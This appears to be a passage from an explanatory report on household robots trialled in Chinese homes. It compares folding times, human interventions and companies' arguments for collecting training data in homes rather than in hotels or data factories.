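| Dining table | Wiped it with a cloth but left crumbs | None reported |
| Full rubbish bag | Failed to pull it out of the bin | Engineer removed it |
| Dishes, kitchen, toilet, floor | None | Housekeeper did all of it |

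A pair of trousers and a cardigan each took nearly nine minutes to fold and stack, and each slipped off the sofa once. Two blouses took about half as long each. Together, the four garments took roughly 27 minutes, or 15 per cent of the visit. GigaAI's PiPER arms averaged 75 seconds when they folded clothes on a table. The robots and garments differ, but the gap gives some idea of how much slower folding can be when the clothes are strewn over a sofa in an unfamiliar flat.

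Lim came up with the request to wipe the table, which wasn't one of the robot's usual tasks. The robot made the right motions with the cloth but moved the detergent aside as if it were in the way. This result, which a company video would probably have left out, shows a skill partly carrying over to a new request.

The "mostly autonomous" robot also needed a good deal of human help. The engineer got it through the door, removed the rubbish bag, and twice fixed a loose wire on its arm and adjusted its unreliable internet connection. None of this involved steering the arms, so a measure of time under remote control could exclude all of it.

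Aunty Tan cleaned the rest of the flat while the robot worked in the living room. The robot couldn't have helped with the dishes, because its grippers aren't waterproof. "Look at the robot, what did it really do?" she asked. Lin Meiqiong, a cleaner whom AFP watched working beside a Quanta in Beijing, said the robot had reduced her workload a bit. The customer there thought it folded a pair of trousers quite well, though this took several minutes.

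### Which robot took ten minutes to fold a garment?

Shen and Du cite "some media reports" as their source for the users' complaints about slow folding, slow tidying of books and spilled water, and they don't name the robot.

The robot in the passage was probably the Quanta. The passage refers to users of a housekeeping service, and X Square and 58.com had been selling one since March, whereas GigaAI hadn't yet opened its trial to ordinary households. Lim's nine minutes for a cardigan is also close to the reported time. But Lim doesn't mention books or a spilled mug, so the complaints must come from other visits or another robot. They aren't evidence about the S1's speed.

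### The case for learning in homes

X Square responds to such complaints by arguing that robots have to work in homes to get better at it. A company representative told Lim that this is much more effective than training in data factories, because every home has a different layout and people keep their things in different places. Zhu makes a similar argument for the S1, contrasting controlled laboratories with messy, constantly changing households. Xu Huazhe, a Tsinghua University academic who has founded a robot company, told 房 and colleagues that the chaos of home data makes it the best material for developing general intelligence.

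All three have robots to promote, but the argument has some independent support. Christoforos Mavrogiannis, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told AFP that developers learn much more by putting a robot out in the world than by keeping it in the lab.

The trials yield too little data for its volume to be their main benefit. About 200 households had booked the Quanta by June, which at three hours each would produce about 600 hours of recordings. GigaBrain-0.7 was trained on more than 20,000 hours of data from real robots. People can also record housework far more cheaply without a robot. Chen Yihao, who runs a training centre for industrial robots in Zhejiang, told 房 and colleagues that his team has people do chores in light wearable sensors and expects to collect 600,000 hours this year.

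Home visits add a record of the robot's own failures. Someone wearing sensors would step over a raised threshold without noticing it, so a wheeled robot wouldn't learn from the recording that the threshold is a problem. In GigaAI's tests, human corrections at the points of failure produced the largest improvements, and robots in homes fail in ways that the developers wouldn't have thought to stage.

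Other companies accept this but would start elsewhere. Huang Qingqiu, co-founder of the robotics company 墨奇智能, told a conference in Wuzhen in November that embodied AI should end up in homes rather than start there. He would first train robots in hotels and serviced apartments, where they can repeat similar tasks many times a day. Zeno, whose two Malo robots spread a duvet together from opposite sides of a bed, is also starting outside the home, in hotels, laundries and care facilities. A hotel has hundreds of nearly identical rooms, so a robot can practise bed-making there without learning a new layout each time.

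GigaAI is now also pursuing work outside private homes. The August text calls furniture malls a "transit station" on the way to the home. In early September the company agreed with the property manager China Resources Mixc Lifestyle to develop robots for cleaning, deliveries and security patrols in housing estates, offices and public spaces, according to ITBear's *华润万象生活牵手极佳视界 共探具身智能机器人物业场景应用新路径* (2026). These jobs would bring robots into residential buildings, but not necessarily into individual flats.

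Companies also have a financial reason to put robots in homes early. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, told Lim that companies know their technology must improve quickly or investors may become sceptical. He expects it will take at least a decade for robots to reliably do most chores without supervision. To show whether home visits are shortening that wait, X Square could publish the folding times and the number of engineer interventions for its first 50 homes and its latest 50.
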